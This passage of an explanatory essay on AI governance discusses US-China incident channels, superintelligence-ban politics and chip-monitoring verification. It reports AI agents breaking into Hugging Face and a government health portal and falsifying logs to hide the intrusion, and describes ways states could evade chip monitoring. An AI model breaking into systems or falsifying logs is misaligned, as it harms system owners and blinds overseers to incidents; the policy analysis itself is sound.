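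AI had a much smaller shock in July 2026, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. Trump and Xi agreed on their channel about two months after the Hugging Face attack. The timing doesn't prove that the attack caused the agreement, but Triolo considers unauthorized access by an agent a likely trigger for alerts.

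These cases mostly produced rules about communication. After Chernobyl, most countries with nuclear power kept building or running reactors. Italy was the main exception. It voted against nuclear power in 1987 and had closed its last reactors by 1990, and it could do so without fearing that a neighbor's reactors would give that country power over it. A government that gave up superintelligence would have that fear, and an accident would remove that fear only if it convinced leaders that they could not control such a system even if they built it first.

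Some politicians already draw that conclusion. In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. US representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, VOA reports. She is one member of Congress, but a worse incident could bring her allies much faster than a declaration would.

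### Breaches that nobody sees

The signs above are useful only if outsiders can observe what states do, and that may get harder. Aarne and Petrie describe how a state might evade a system for monitoring AI chips. It could secretly manufacture powerful chips without the monitoring device, stockpile legal ones and assemble them into a cluster, or divert monitored chips to a hidden data center and tamper with them. Training a large model this way would take many chips, but running or modifying an existing one against the rules might take only a few, and stealing a powerful model might require compromising only one device.

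They expect that such a system could still govern the most powerful models if small amounts of computing power went unregistered. That depends on those models continuing to need enormous clusters. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with far fewer chips, a hidden project becomes easier to build and a ban becomes harder to verify.

A state could also respect a limit at home while its companies trained models on rented chips in another country, so inspectors would need to know who was using each data center as well as where it was.

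Governments may not always know about their own breaches. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. If other agents did this more successfully, officials could sincerely tell a rival that there had been no incident, and months without an alert on the US-China channel would not show that nothing had gone wrong.
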